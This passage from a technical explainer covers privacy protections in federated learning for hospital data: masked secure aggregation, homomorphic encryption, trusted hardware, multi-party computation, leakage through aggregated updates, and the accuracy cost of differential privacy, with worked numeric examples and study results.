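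Sites may spend more time waiting for each other than computing, because they move through the steps together and each step lasts until the slowest site finishes. When Bonawitz and colleagues ran 500 clients across distant data centres, a round took each client 13 seconds on average, although a client's own computing had taken less than a second in their local tests. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) proposes a protocol in which each client sends a single message and does not have to wait for the others.

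### Masks shared with a few neighbours

Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues showed in *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (2020) that each site needs to share masks with only a few other sites, called its neighbours. The number of neighbours per site grows with the logarithm of the number of sites. Each site also splits its secrets only among its neighbours. *OLYMPIA* (2023), a framework for comparing such protocols, notes that if every site is a neighbour of every other, the protocol is the same as the 2017 one.

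One way to choose neighbours is to put the sites in random order around a circle and connect each to the nearest few on both sides. The links must connect all the honest sites in one network. If six hospitals were split into two groups of three with no masks between the groups, the masks would cancel within each group, and the server could compute two subtotals instead of one total. Colluding sites can cause the same problem, because the server can remove any mask they share with honest sites. *Zeph* (2021) states that the network must still be connected after all colluding sites and their links are removed.

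In Bell and colleagues' protocol, each of 10,000 clients needs to communicate with only 3% of the others, or about 300. Each client can then be sure that the total includes at least 5,000 other updates, even if 5% of clients are corrupt and another 5% drop out. With ten hospitals, the protocol reduces communication much less, because each hospital has only nine possible partners. A hospital that communicated with very few of them would also depend on those few not colluding.

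### Simpler keys for a fixed group

When membership is stable, hospitals can avoid setting up new keys and shares in every round. Zhang and colleagues propose doing this with threshold signature based masking key generation (TSKG). Each hospital creates one long-term secret and shares it once, before training begins. For each round, the hospital derives a temporary key from that secret and a new public number.

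The line from the Shamir example shows how recovery works. Hospital 3's long-term secret is 16, and hospitals 1 and 2 hold the shares 41 and 66. The starting height of the line is twice the first share minus the second: 2 × 41 − 66 = 16. In each round, everyone derives a new public number $h$, and hospital 3 uses $h^{16}$ as its temporary key. If the server needs this key, hospitals 1 and 2 send it $h^{41}$ and $h^{66}$ instead of their shares. The server then calculates

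$$\frac{(h^{41})^2}{h^{66}} = h^{16}$$

With numbers of realistic size, the server cannot recover 16 from $h^{16}$. It obtains the temporary key for this round, but the next round has a different $h$ and therefore a different key. The hospitals can keep using their original shares. Since they no longer send shares during training, they do not need to set up encrypted channels for them in each round.

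TSKG assumes that no new hospital joins after the start. A hospital may miss a round, but Zhang and colleagues leave changes in membership to additional checks that they do not describe. They tested the method only with semi-honest participants and did not prove the security of a complete aggregation protocol that uses it. Each hospital's long-term secret also needs careful protection, because anyone who obtained it could calculate that hospital's temporary keys for every round.

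LERNA (Li, Lin and colleagues) and *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) are also designed for training that needs many sums in a row. LERNA reuses a single set of shares, which saves one exchange of messages per aggregation.

### A trial on EEG recordings

In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, Rajabi and Toorani (2026) tested mask-based aggregation on EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They used 2,717 recordings from Temple University Hospital, about half labelled normal and half abnormal, and trained a small network with 60,034 weights to tell them apart. They simulated the federation on one computer with 10, 40 or 70 sites. In each run, about four fifths of the sites trained the model and the rest tested it.

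They built four variants in Flower, a software framework for federated learning. All four use self-masks, secret sharing and a sparse network of neighbours. With 10, 40 and 70 sites, each site has 5, 9 and 11 neighbours. The variants differ in the server they guard against and in whether the sites can check the total:

- The semi-honest variant has no further checks.
- The malicious variant ties the server to one list of public keys. Sites also sign statements about who took part, and release their shares only after receiving enough signed acknowledgements. It assumes that the first registration of keys is honest.
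- Two further variants add an auxiliary notary to the semi-honest and the malicious version. The notary is a separate party that helps the sites check the server's total.

The notary publishes random multipliers. Suppose the multiplier is 3 and the hospitals hold 12, 7 and 20. They send the notary 36, 21 and 60, which add up to 117. If the server announces the correct total of 39, the hospitals can confirm that 3 × 39 = 117. If it announces 40, the check fails because 3 × 40 = 120.

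The check is weaker for a long update. With multipliers of 3 and 5 for two weights, the server could raise the first total by 5 and lower the second by 3 without changing the result. Rajabi and Toorani publish the multipliers before the server announces its total, so they describe the notary as a lightweight check rather than full protection. The notary also takes its list of contributors from the server, so the check still succeeds if the server leaves a hospital out of both the list and the total. The hospitals have to trust the notary and the server not to collude. The notary also learns a little about each update from the numbers it receives.

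The table shows the average time and traffic per round, calculated from the study's totals over 100 rounds. Accuracy is the average over all 100 rounds, not the accuracy of the finished model. Each cell gives the results for 10, 40 and 70 sites in that order.

| Version | Seconds per round | Protocol traffic per round, MB | Mean accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federated averaging | 63 / 103 / 180 | not reported | not kept |
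| 2017 protocol, all pairs | 99 / 165 / 303 | 2.5 / 11.2 / 21.5 | not kept |
| Semi-honest | 98 / 160 / 279 | 2.5 / 10.0 / 17.7 | 79.4 / 70.4 / 58.6 |
| Malicious | 99 / 161 / 282 | 2.6 / 11.0 / 20.0 | 79.2 / 68.8 / 60.3 |
| Semi-honest with notary | 100 / 161 / 284 | 4.9 / 19.8 / 34.8 | 79.7 / 77.7 / 58.7 |
| Malicious with notary | 99 / 166 / 285 | 5.0 / 20.7 / 37.2 | 79.8 / 67.4 / 66.1 |

Rounds took about 55% longer with the semi-honest variant than with plain averaging, whatever the number of sites. Little of the extra time came from the cryptographic calculations. With ten sites, the variant added about 35 seconds to each round, but the whole aggregation stage took less than a tenth of a second. The study does not explain the rest. Some of it may come from simulating many sites and their additional messages on one machine, so the delay could be quite different in real hospitals.

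Protection against a malicious server added less than five seconds to a round and up to 13% to the traffic. The notary roughly doubled the traffic. Even so, 5 MB per round among ten hospitals is very little for an institutional connection, though a model with 60 million weights would need about a thousand times as much.

The sparse network made aggregation much faster only in the larger federations. With 70 sites, the aggregation stage took 8.1 seconds per round under the 2017 protocol and 0.5 seconds under the semi-honest variant. With ten sites, both took about a tenth of a second. A typical hospital federation could therefore keep the simpler arrangement, where every pair of sites shares a mask.

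The accuracy figures show that a model can learn under secure aggregation, but not whether the protection reduces accuracy, because Rajabi and Toorani did not keep the accuracy results for plain averaging. They also did not give every variant the same division of recordings or the same random starting point. These differences probably explain why one notary variant reached 77.7% accuracy with 40 sites, since the notary does not change the updates.

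The figures also don't show that larger federations learn less well, because the amount of training data changed too. Each site had 250 recordings in the smallest federation, 30 in the middle one and 18 in the largest, and the total fell by about half. The 70-site results come from a single run.

The trial did not test the protocol under failure or attack. No site dropped out on purpose, and the server never sent conflicting lists. The design also does not stop a malicious site from poisoning the model by sending updates that damage it or plant hidden behaviour. Nor does it prevent anyone from inferring information about patients from the combined update or the final model.

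## Other ways to protect the aggregation step

Masking is one of several ways to combine updates without letting the aggregator read them. Developers also use "secure aggregation" for arrangements with different guarantees, so it helps to ask who could read a single hospital's update. With masking, nobody can unless enough hospitals help the server to meet the recovery threshold.

Encrypted connections do not hide updates from the server that receives them. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* explains that in an earlier version of the company's medical training software, hospitals sent updates over encrypted connections, but the server could still see every update it received.

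### Adding encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, called ciphertexts, without decrypting them. Federated averaging needs little more than addition, so an additively homomorphic scheme is enough. The hospitals encrypt their updates, the server adds the ciphertexts, and decrypting the result gives the sum of the updates.

In a toy version, the secret key is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 100. Each hospital picks a random number, multiplies it by the key and adds the hospital's own value. The ciphertext consists of the random number and the result.

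| Hospital | Value | Calculation | Ciphertext, modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 23 × 7 + 12 = 173 | (23, 73) |
| 2 | 7 | 41 × 7 + 7 = 294 | (41, 94) |
| 3 | 20 | 65 × 7 + 20 = 475 | (65, 75) |

The server adds the first numbers and the second numbers separately and gets (29, 42). Anyone with the key can then calculate 42 − 29 × 7 = −161, which is 39 modulo 100, the correct total.

The toy version is easy to break because anyone who knows one hospital's value can work out the key. Real schemes use thousands of numbers per ciphertext and add small random errors that make the key infeasible to find. They usually encrypt with a public key and decrypt with a separate secret key. CKKS, a scheme common in federated learning, works with fractions and treats the errors like rounding, so the decrypted sum differs very slightly from the true sum.

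Homomorphic encryption reveals less to the server than masking, which lets the server see the sum of the hospitals' updates. The server can add the encrypted updates and return the encrypted total to the hospitals without seeing the new model. This matters to hospitals that want to keep the model from the company running the server.

### Who holds the key

The simplest arrangement gives every hospital the same secret key and the server none. The server cannot decrypt anything by itself, but it can decrypt everything if one hospital reveals the key. For example, with the key from hospital 3, the server can decrypt hospital 1's ciphertext by computing 73 − 23 × 7 = −88, which is 12 modulo 100. Masking among ten hospitals with a threshold of 6 protects the other five even if five hospitals help a semi-honest server.

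One organisation may also have both the key and the ciphertexts, for example if the leading hospital runs the aggregator. A similar situation arose in a Swedish trial by Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026), reported in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*. They trained models of heart disease risk on registry data for 660,427 people, divided among four sites. The virtual server that ran the aggregator also hosted two of the sites, and the sites decrypted the combined update themselves, so an administrator of that server might have been able to take a site's key and decrypt the updates from the other two. This was a technical trial in which the platform had distributed the data to the sites, but in a real federation with the same layout, encryption would offer little protection against the server's administrator.

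The usual solution is to divide the key so that nobody holds all of it. Suppose the three hospitals hold the parts 2, 4 and 1, which add up to 7. Each publishes a public key made from its part, and the server adds these into a joint public key that all three use for encryption. To decrypt the total (29, 42), each hospital multiplies 29 by its own part. The answers are 58, 116 and 29, which add up to 203. Subtracting 203 from 42 gives 39 modulo 100, as before. If hospital 3 colludes with the server, it can contribute only its own part. In a real scheme, each hospital also adds a small error to its answer, because otherwise the server could divide 58 by 29 and learn hospital 1's part.

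The protection can fail if each hospital encrypts with its own key instead of the joint key, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *DHSA*. Hospital 1 would encrypt its value, 12, with its part of the key, 2, and send (23, 58), because 23 × 2 + 12 = 58. To decrypt the total, the server would need hospital 1 to send 23 × 2 = 46, which the server could subtract from 58 to get 12. With a joint key, the numbers the hospitals send for decryption apply only to the total.

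The hospitals must also be sure they are decrypting the total. In the toy version, a malicious server could pass off hospital 1's ciphertext as the total and ask everyone to help decrypt it. Liu and colleagues assume a semi-honest server, which would not do this.

If decryption requires every part of the key, one absent hospital can stop a round. Threshold encryption avoids this by letting any agreed number of key holders decrypt, much as the masking protocol lets any $t$ sites recover a secret. In *A multiparty homomorphic encryption approach to confidential federated Kaplan–Meier survival analysis*, Veeraragavan, Boudko and Nygård (2026) assign decryption to a committee. Their method calculates survival curves, which show the estimated share of patients still alive over time, and does not train a model. If the committee assembles the decrypted total, the coordinator sees only ciphertexts.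 If the coordinator assembles it, it may briefly see the total counts of patients and deaths.

Some threshold schemes need a trusted third party to distribute the key shares. Liu and colleagues avoid this by combining a joint key with masks. Each hospital generates its mask from a short secret seed, and the generator is designed so that the sum of the masks almost equals the mask generated from the sum of the seeds. The hospitals encrypt only the seeds, learn their sum and use it to remove the combined mask from the total of the updates. Even if the server colludes with all but two hospitals, it cannot separate those two hospitals' updates. The method sends about 1.5 times as much data as unprotected training. However, it assumes that every hospital stays available, because if an update is missing, the summed seeds no longer match the masks in the total.

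### How much encryption slows training

De Marchi, Ciotti and colleagues (2026) write in *Putting the I in AML*, a review of AI in leukaemia care, that homomorphic encryption can slow training "roughly fifteenfold", but give no source. In *FedML-HE*, Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023) described a fifteenfold increase in both computation and communication as common, citing a 2022 benchmark of encryption software by Gouert, Mouris and Tsoutsos. The review's figure probably goes back to this benchmark, which compared encryption libraries and did not time training in hospitals.

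A fifteenfold increase in message size is about right. When NVIDIA encrypted a model that outlines the spleen in CT scans, each update grew from 19 to 283 MB. The encryption settings explain most of this growth. One ciphertext holds up to 4,096 weights, which take up about 16 KB unencrypted. The ciphertext consists of two lists of 8,192 large numbers and takes up roughly 200 to 260 KB, or 12 to 16 times as much.

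The growth in size is much greater for a very small model, because a nearly empty ciphertext is as large as a full one. Sharma and colleagues trained a neural network with 66 weights, and its encrypted updates took up 5.4 MB. *SenseCrypt* (2025) reports that Paillier, an older scheme, enlarges the data more than 64 times.

Training time usually increases much less than message size, because hospitals spend most of each round training. In NVIDIA's tests, encrypting the full model made training 16–20% longer. The server and the simulated hospitals shared one machine, so these figures exclude the time needed to send larger messages over a real network. Jin and colleagues allowed for a fast network when they timed ResNet-50, a common image model. With encryption, local training fell from 96% to 70% of each cycle, so cycles became about 37% longer if the training itself took the same time. *Encrypted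 federated learning for secure decentralized collaboration in cancer image analysis* reports that encryption, decryption and encrypted aggregation took less than 1% of computing time for a radiology model and less than 5% for a pathology model.

Encryption takes a larger share of the time when local training is short relative to the size of the model. In *FedBit* (2025), encryption on an ordinary processor took about half of the total time for models that classify small everyday photographs. Specialised hardware reduced this to between 4% and 5%.

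The Swedish trial ran over the public internet, with two of its sites on commercial clouds. Training the neural network took 10.5 hours without protection and 17.7 hours with encryption, or 69% longer. But encryption and decryption together took only about 0.02 seconds per round, or 5 seconds over 250 rounds. A run that added noise instead of encrypting took almost as long, at 17.4 hours, so most of the delay must have had another cause. One possible cause is that some sites used small cloud machines, at least one of which shared its processor with other customers.

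Sharma and colleagues also trained a simpler model with 11 weights, which took slightly less time with encryption than without. They report an encrypted update of 1.8 KB for this model, which is too small for even one ciphertext at the settings they describe, so the comparison may not be reliable. Encryption did not reduce the neural network's AUC, which was 0.686 with encryption and 0.680 without.

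Hospitals can keep messages smaller and training faster by encrypting only part of the model. When NVIDIA encrypted three layers, messages grew to 43 MB and training took at most 5% longer. Jin and colleagues encrypt the weights whose gradients are most sensitive to the training data. On a small image network, encrypting the top 10% stopped the reconstruction attack they tried, while 42.5% had to be encrypted when weights were chosen at random. Korkmaz (2025) adds noise to the unencrypted part of the model or scrambles it, and reports running up to 90% faster than with full encryption.

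Partial encryption does not guarantee in general that the readable weights are harmless. Jin and colleagues used the original 2019 reconstruction method on images, and later attacks can do better. A membership test might also work on the 90% of weights that remain readable.

### Protected server hardware

A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that runs a program in isolation from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so the operating system and the machine's administrators cannot read it. An aggregation program inside this area can decrypt the hospitals' updates, average them normally and release only the result. It can also check individual updates for extreme values, which is harder with masks or homomorphic encryption.

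Before sending anything, a hospital needs evidence that the right program is running on genuine hardware. It gets this through remote attestation:

1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The machine signs the fingerprint and the program's public key with a protected signing key, which the manufacturer has certified.
3. The hospital verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved.
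4. If both checks succeed, the hospital encrypts its update with the program's public key.

Attestation identifies the program but does not show that its code is free of mistakes. Someone the hospitals trust has to review that code, and each new version needs a new approval because its fingerprint changes.

Physical attacks are a more serious problem for a server outside the hospital. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail on protected hardware from Intel and AMD. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Because the same data at the same memory address always produced the same ciphertext, they could recover secrets, including attestation keys.

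An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected computer look genuine. A hospital would then complete all four steps successfully and send its update to a machine whose owner can read it. A key stolen from a different server could also work, unless the hospital checks which machine it is dealing with.

The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its software, so an intruder cannot carry it out over the internet alone. Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. A hospital that uses an outside server therefore still has to trust the data centre to control who can touch the machine.

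### Splitting each update between servers

Hospitals can also split each update between two servers run by different organisations. To send the value 12, hospital 1 sends a random number, 85, to server A and 27 to server B, because 85 + 27 is 12 modulo 100. Hospital 2 splits 7 into 40 and 67, and hospital 3 splits 20 into 91 and 29. Server A's numbers add up to 16 and server B's to 23, modulo 100. These totals add up to 39, the sum of the three hospitals' values, although neither server has seen any hospital's value.

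If the two servers share what they received, they can read every update. The hospitals therefore need two independent operators, and two machines at one company would not be enough. The calculation is simple, but basic splitting roughly doubles the upload.

Splitting values in this way is one form of multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. *Horizontal federated learning and assessment of Cox models* describes using multi-party computation to check a survival model. This check added more overhead than the federated training did, but the paper describes the overhead as manageable because the calculation was fairly simple and not urgent.

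### The Personal Health Train

The Personal Health Train is a system that sends analysis programs to hospitals instead of collecting their data. Choudhury, Volmer and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Privacy-Preserving Health Care Analytics and Implementation of the Personal Health Train*, used it to link 12 hospitals in eight countries. The hospitals trained a model to outline lung tumours in CT scans. They had data from 2,078 patients, of whom 1,606 were in the training set. The hospitals trained in two groups, one for 64 rounds and the other for 26.

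The system has a central server for coordination and a separate "secure aggregation server". In each round, every hospital sends its weights and a digital token valid for that round to the aggregation server, which checks the token before averaging the weights. The researcher who started the training receives only the final model.

Despite its name, the aggregation server reads every hospital's weights unencrypted. It is a trusted aggregator, protected by access rules and isolation instead of cryptography. The token shows that a message comes from a registered hospital. This keeps outsiders from sending or downloading models, but it does not limit what the server's administrators can see. The company Medical Data Works hosted both servers on separate Microsoft Azure machines, so the hospitals had to trust its staff and, to some extent, Microsoft.

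The hospitals also had to trust the averaging program. The researcher specifies it as a software package when starting a task, and the aggregation server downloads and runs it. A package with a mistake or a hidden function could copy the updates elsewhere unless the partners inspected it first.

Choudhury and colleagues conclude that careful infrastructure design can prevent data leakage. Their design gives fewer people access to intermediate results. The standard version of Vantage6, the underlying software, stores these results on the central server, whereas their version keeps them on an isolated machine that researchers cannot open. If the isolation works, this helps protect the results from curious researchers and outsiders.

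The evidence does not support the broader claim. Choudhury and colleagues checked the system against a standard list of web security risks, such as weak access control and poor encryption, but they do not report trying to reconstruct scans or test for membership in the training data using the weights on the server. They argue that sending weights instead of gradients prevents gradient leakage, but acknowledge that sending weights has risks too. Anyone who can read the aggregation server's files can still work out each hospital's update from its weights. The team suggests adding homomorphic encryption.

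### Comparing the arrangements

Computation is easier to measure than the work of running each system. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Gorkhali and Shrestha, 2026) rates the operational complexity of secure aggregation as medium and that of homomorphic encryption as very high, but these ratings are judgements from a literature review. The effort depends heavily on who manages the keys and what happens when a hospital drops out. A trusted aggregator is the simplest to run. In the Personal Health Train, its averaging step took about 60 seconds per round, compared with 40 minutes of training at each hospital.

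| Arrangement | Whom the hospitals must trust | What exposes one hospital's update | Computing cost | Operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Enough hospitals not to help the server | Collusion that reaches the threshold | Low; about 1.25 times the traffic for ten sites | Key exchange and dropout recovery |
| Homomorphic encryption, shared key | Every hospital, and whoever distributes the key | One hospital or administrator giving the server the key | Messages about 15 times larger; training often 1–37% longer | Key distribution and storage |
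| Homomorphic encryption, divided key | Enough key holders not to help the server | Collusion by enough key holders, or a false total that they agree to decrypt | Similar, plus joint decryption; about 1.5 times the traffic when combined with masks | Joint key set-up, with key holders available to decrypt |
| Trusted hardware | The chip maker, the code reviewers and those with physical access | A software flaw, a physical attack or a forged attestation | Ordinary averaging, plus some overhead for isolation | Suitable servers, and code approval for each version |
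| Several servers | At least one operator not to collude | All the operators sharing their data | About twice the upload with two servers | Contracts with independent operators |
| Trusted aggregator, such as the Personal Health Train | The server's operator, its cloud host and the averaging program | A dishonest administrator, a break-in or a faulty program | Very low | Access control, monitoring and audits |

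## What the sum still reveals, and what added noise costs

Even if secure aggregation works perfectly and the aggregator learns only the sum of the updates, that sum still depends on every patient's record. Every hospital can also calculate the sum, because the new shared model is the sum divided by the total number of patients. How much the sum reveals depends mainly on how many hospitals contribute and whether the same ones contribute every time.

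### Small federations and collusion

With two hospitals, secure aggregation does not hide either update from the other hospital. Suppose the hospitals with 1,000 and 3,000 patients train without the third. Their values for one weight are 0.2 and 0.4, so the average weighted by patients is 0.35. The first hospital multiplies 0.35 by 4,000 patients to get 1,400, subtracts its own contribution of 200, and divides the remaining 1,200 by 3,000 to get 0.4, the second hospital's value. The first hospital can repeat this for every weight and then attack the result like any other single update. Masking still hides the two updates from an outside server.

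In a federation of ten, nine hospitals that pool their updates can expose the tenth's in the same way. Even without the hospitals colluding, a contractor that administers the training computers at nine of them may have staff who already have access to all nine updates.

The sum also reveals more about a very large hospital's update. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) describes a simulated federation of five care units, built from a public database of hospital records. The emergency department had 80% of the admissions, so a weighted average of the five updates would consist mostly of that department's update.

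### How well other updates hide one update

*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a single update disappears among the others, as many researchers assume. It treats the other sites' updates as random noise that covers the target's update. The server knows that a site sent one of two possible updates and has to decide from the sum which one it was.

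In one of their simplified cases, every other site contributes values spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the two candidate updates differ by 1 in every weight. With $n$ other sites and $d$ weights, the two possible sums are about

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{12\,d}{n}}$$

standard deviations apart. With 20 other sites, a server that balances its two kinds of error is wrong about 11% of the time for a model with 10 weights, 4% for 20 weights and 0.7% for 40 weights. Guessing would be wrong half the time. Each weight gives the server a little more evidence, and real models have thousands or millions of weights. Ngo and colleagues also found low error rates with updates from models trained on census records and handwritten digits.

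The attack shows that secure aggregation by itself gives no strong guarantee against a server detecting a patient in the sum. However, the attack uses the two candidate updates that are easiest to tell apart. Two updates that differ by one patient among thousands would be much closer together, so the result does not show that a server can usually detect a patient.

*Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) proves that other sites' updates can provide a formal privacy guarantee if the updates' randomness follows a bell curve and varies in every direction. Hospital data can easily break the second condition. If only one hospital uses a certain diagnosis code, the other hospitals' gradients for that code's weight in a simple linear model are zero, so the sum for that weight is the one hospital's own value.

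### When the members change

Secure aggregation protects each round separately, but a server can compare rounds. Suppose three hospitals report how many patients have a certain diagnosis, and the counts are 12, 7 and 20, for a total of 39. If hospital 3 misses the next report and the other counts have not changed, the total is 19, and the difference of 20 is hospital 3's count.

When the hospitals are training a model, the difference between the sums only approximates hospital 3's value, because hospitals 1 and 2 start the next round from a different model. They might send 11 and 9 instead of 12 and 7, which makes the difference 39 − 20 = 19, while hospital 3's actual value was 20.

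An attacker can improve the estimate by combining many rounds. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, treat each round as an equation with known members, a known total and unknown individual contributions. They reduce the error by estimating only the few numbers that a membership test needs, rather than whole updates. The attacker needs a record of the shared models, a list of who took part in each round and some similar data to build the test. Either the server or a participating site could have these, and the other sites could not detect the attack.

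This method depends on membership changing between rounds. If the same ten hospitals finish every round, each equation contains the sum of the same ten contributions, so more rounds do not help separate them. A stable hospital federation is therefore safer in this respect than a phone system that picks new participants each round. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) treats the choice of participants as part of the protocol, so that its privacy guarantee can cover several rounds.

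A malicious server can isolate one hospital's update even if no participant drops out. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) describes attacks in which the server sends different models to different participants. If it chooses models that make everyone except the target return updates close to zero, the sum is almost exactly the target's update, however many sites take part. Hospitals can detect this before training by comparing fingerprints of the models they received.

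### What the finished model reveals

Everyone who receives the final model can study it indefinitely. Models often fit their training cases more closely than new ones, so an unusually confident and correct prediction suggests that a record was in the training data. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) cites work that reconstructed training images from a model's released weights.

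Masks and encryption protect the calculation but not its result. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* notes that homomorphic encryption does not stop a model's predictions from revealing what it learned. An attacker who has only the final model can test whether a patient was in the training data, but may be unable to tell which hospital treated the patient.

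The simulated attacks that sites can run before releasing an *FPLIER* model cover only the attacks that someone thought to try.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about one record, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It does this by adding randomness to the calculation. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be a randomised procedure, such as training a model. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

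$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

When epsilon is small, the procedure is almost equally likely to produce a given result with or without the patient's record. At an epsilon of 0.1, the record can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely. This limit rises to 2.7 times at an epsilon of 1 and almost 3,000 times at 8.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the data. If delta is zero, seeing the result can raise this to at most 52% at an epsilon of 0.1, 73% at 1, 95% at 3 and 99.97% at 8. Real attacks usually fall well short of these limits. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, a 2025 review by Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, describes studies in which moderate noise made membership attacks less successful, and others in which attacks still worked when the noise was weak.

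Delta allows a small probability that the epsilon limit fails. It should be well below one divided by the number of patients, because otherwise a procedure that published one randomly chosen patient's complete record could meet the definition.

The amount of noise depends on how much one record can change the result. Suppose ten hospitals each have 20 patients with a rare complication and want to publish the total, which is 200. One patient can change the total by at most 1. For an epsilon below 1, a standard formula gives the necessary standard deviation of bell-curve noise:

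$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest possible change. With $\Delta = 1$, an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.00001, the standard deviation of the noise is 9.7. The published total will usually be within about 10 of the true one.

Gradients have no natural limit on their size, so training has to impose one. The usual method, DP-SGD, calculates each patient's gradient separately and clips it, which means shrinking it if it exceeds a fixed length. It then adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients and takes a training step. Each step uses up some of the privacy budget, so a stated epsilon means little unless it covers every step in every round.

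### Protecting a patient or a whole hospital

Differential privacy protects each record, which may be defined as a scan, an admission, a patient or everything a hospital holds. If a record is one patient, the result would be nearly as likely without that patient, whereas if it is everything a hospital holds, the result would be nearly as likely without any of the hospital's patients. The hospital-level guarantee therefore also hides whether the hospital took part and what is unusual about its patients.

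Protecting a whole hospital requires far more noise than protecting one record. In the example, if each hospital may report at most 20 cases, removing one hospital can change the total by up to 20 instead of 1. The noise then needs a standard deviation of 194, almost as large as the total. A phone company can protect each participant's whole dataset because the noise is spread over thousands of participants. The five-unit study estimates that a simple form of site-level protection would have given an epsilon between 100,000 and 1,000,000, which is effectively no protection. Hospital federations therefore usually protect individual records instead of whole hospitals.

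A privacy guarantee for each admission is weaker than one for each patient. If a patient was admitted four times, an epsilon of 1 per admission means an epsilon of up to 4 for the patient, and delta grows too.

### Noise at each site and noise in the sum

Hospitals can add noise in three ways, and the amount they need depends on whom they trust.

If each hospital wants protection even from the aggregator, it must add enough noise to protect its own upload. In the example, every hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 9.7 to its count of 20. Independent noise partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of hospitals:

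$$\sqrt{10} \times 9.7 \approx 31$$

If the aggregator adds the noise after summing, noise of 9.7 is enough for the total of 200. Each patient has the same guarantee in the published result, with less than a third of the noise. *Similarity Weighted Aggregation with Global Differential Privacy for Federated Brain Lesion Segmentation* (2026) adds noise at the server. This protects patients from people who receive the model, but the server sees the exact sum.

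Secure aggregation makes a third arrangement possible, in which each hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 3.1 to its count before masking it. That is too little noise to protect a single count, but the masking prevents anyone from seeing one. The noise from all ten hospitals combines to a standard deviation of 9.7 in the sum, so even the server receives only a protected total.

If five hospitals collude with the server by revealing the noise they added, the server can subtract it. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of 6.9, and epsilon rises from 0.5 to 0.71, which weakens the privacy guarantee. To prepare for this, each hospital can add somewhat more noise than an equal share.

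*Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2025), Tin Hoang's master's dissertation at the University of Surrey, shows how hard it is for a few sites to protect themselves separately. Hoang trained models to recognise Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans divided among two to four sites, each of which added its own noise. He tried epsilons from 100 to 2,000. At the smaller values, a site's training error rose during training instead of falling. Yet even an epsilon of 100 allows one record to change the probability of a result by a factor with 44 digits. Adjusting the noise during training improved accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, but the guarantees were still too weak to be meaningful.

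### The cost in accuracy

The published version of the review, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), covers 74 studies. It concludes that models can remain clinically acceptable when epsilon is about 10, especially for images, but often lose substantial accuracy when it is about 1. Losses are larger when the dataset is small or varied.

The table gives examples from the review and from the chest X-ray study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, who used 591,884 images from five datasets. The X-ray figures are averages over the datasets. Epsilon is in brackets.

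| Task | Source | Without noise | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT, AUC | Mohammadi and colleagues | 0.997 | 0.993 (8) | 0.92 (0.5) |
| Skin images, accuracy | Mohammadi and colleagues | 69% | 61% (10) | 43% (3) |
| Brain MRI, federated, accuracy | Mohammadi and colleagues | 90.1% | 90% (10) | 81.6% (1) |
| Chest X-rays, model pretrained on ordinary photographs, AUC | Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | 0.846 | 0.726 (up to 9) | 0.668 (up to 1) |
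| Chest X-rays, model pretrained on other chest X-rays, AUC | Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | 0.871 | 0.830 (up to 9) | 0.821 (up to 1) |

In the chest X-ray results, performance under added noise depended heavily on the starting weights. A model that already recognises chest X-rays has less to learn from noisy gradients, and at the strictest privacy setting it lost about 0.05 in AUC. The model pretrained on photographs lost 0.18. Models trained from random weights were close to chance at every level of protection.

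However, the better starting model was pretrained on an American collection of patient X-rays without any noise. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues protected those patients too, at an epsilon of about 8, the final AUC at the strictest setting fell from 0.821 to 0.772. They also tried training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, so that the noise affected fewer numbers. On the two datasets they tested, this roughly halved the loss from strict privacy for the model pretrained on X-rays.

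An epsilon near 10 does not always preserve accuracy. In *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), the AUC of a model pretrained on photographs fell from 0.888 to 0.766 at an epsilon of 8.6. Reducing epsilon to 1 lowered the AUC by only another 0.021. Most of the loss came from introducing clipping and noise, so a larger epsilon would have recovered little.

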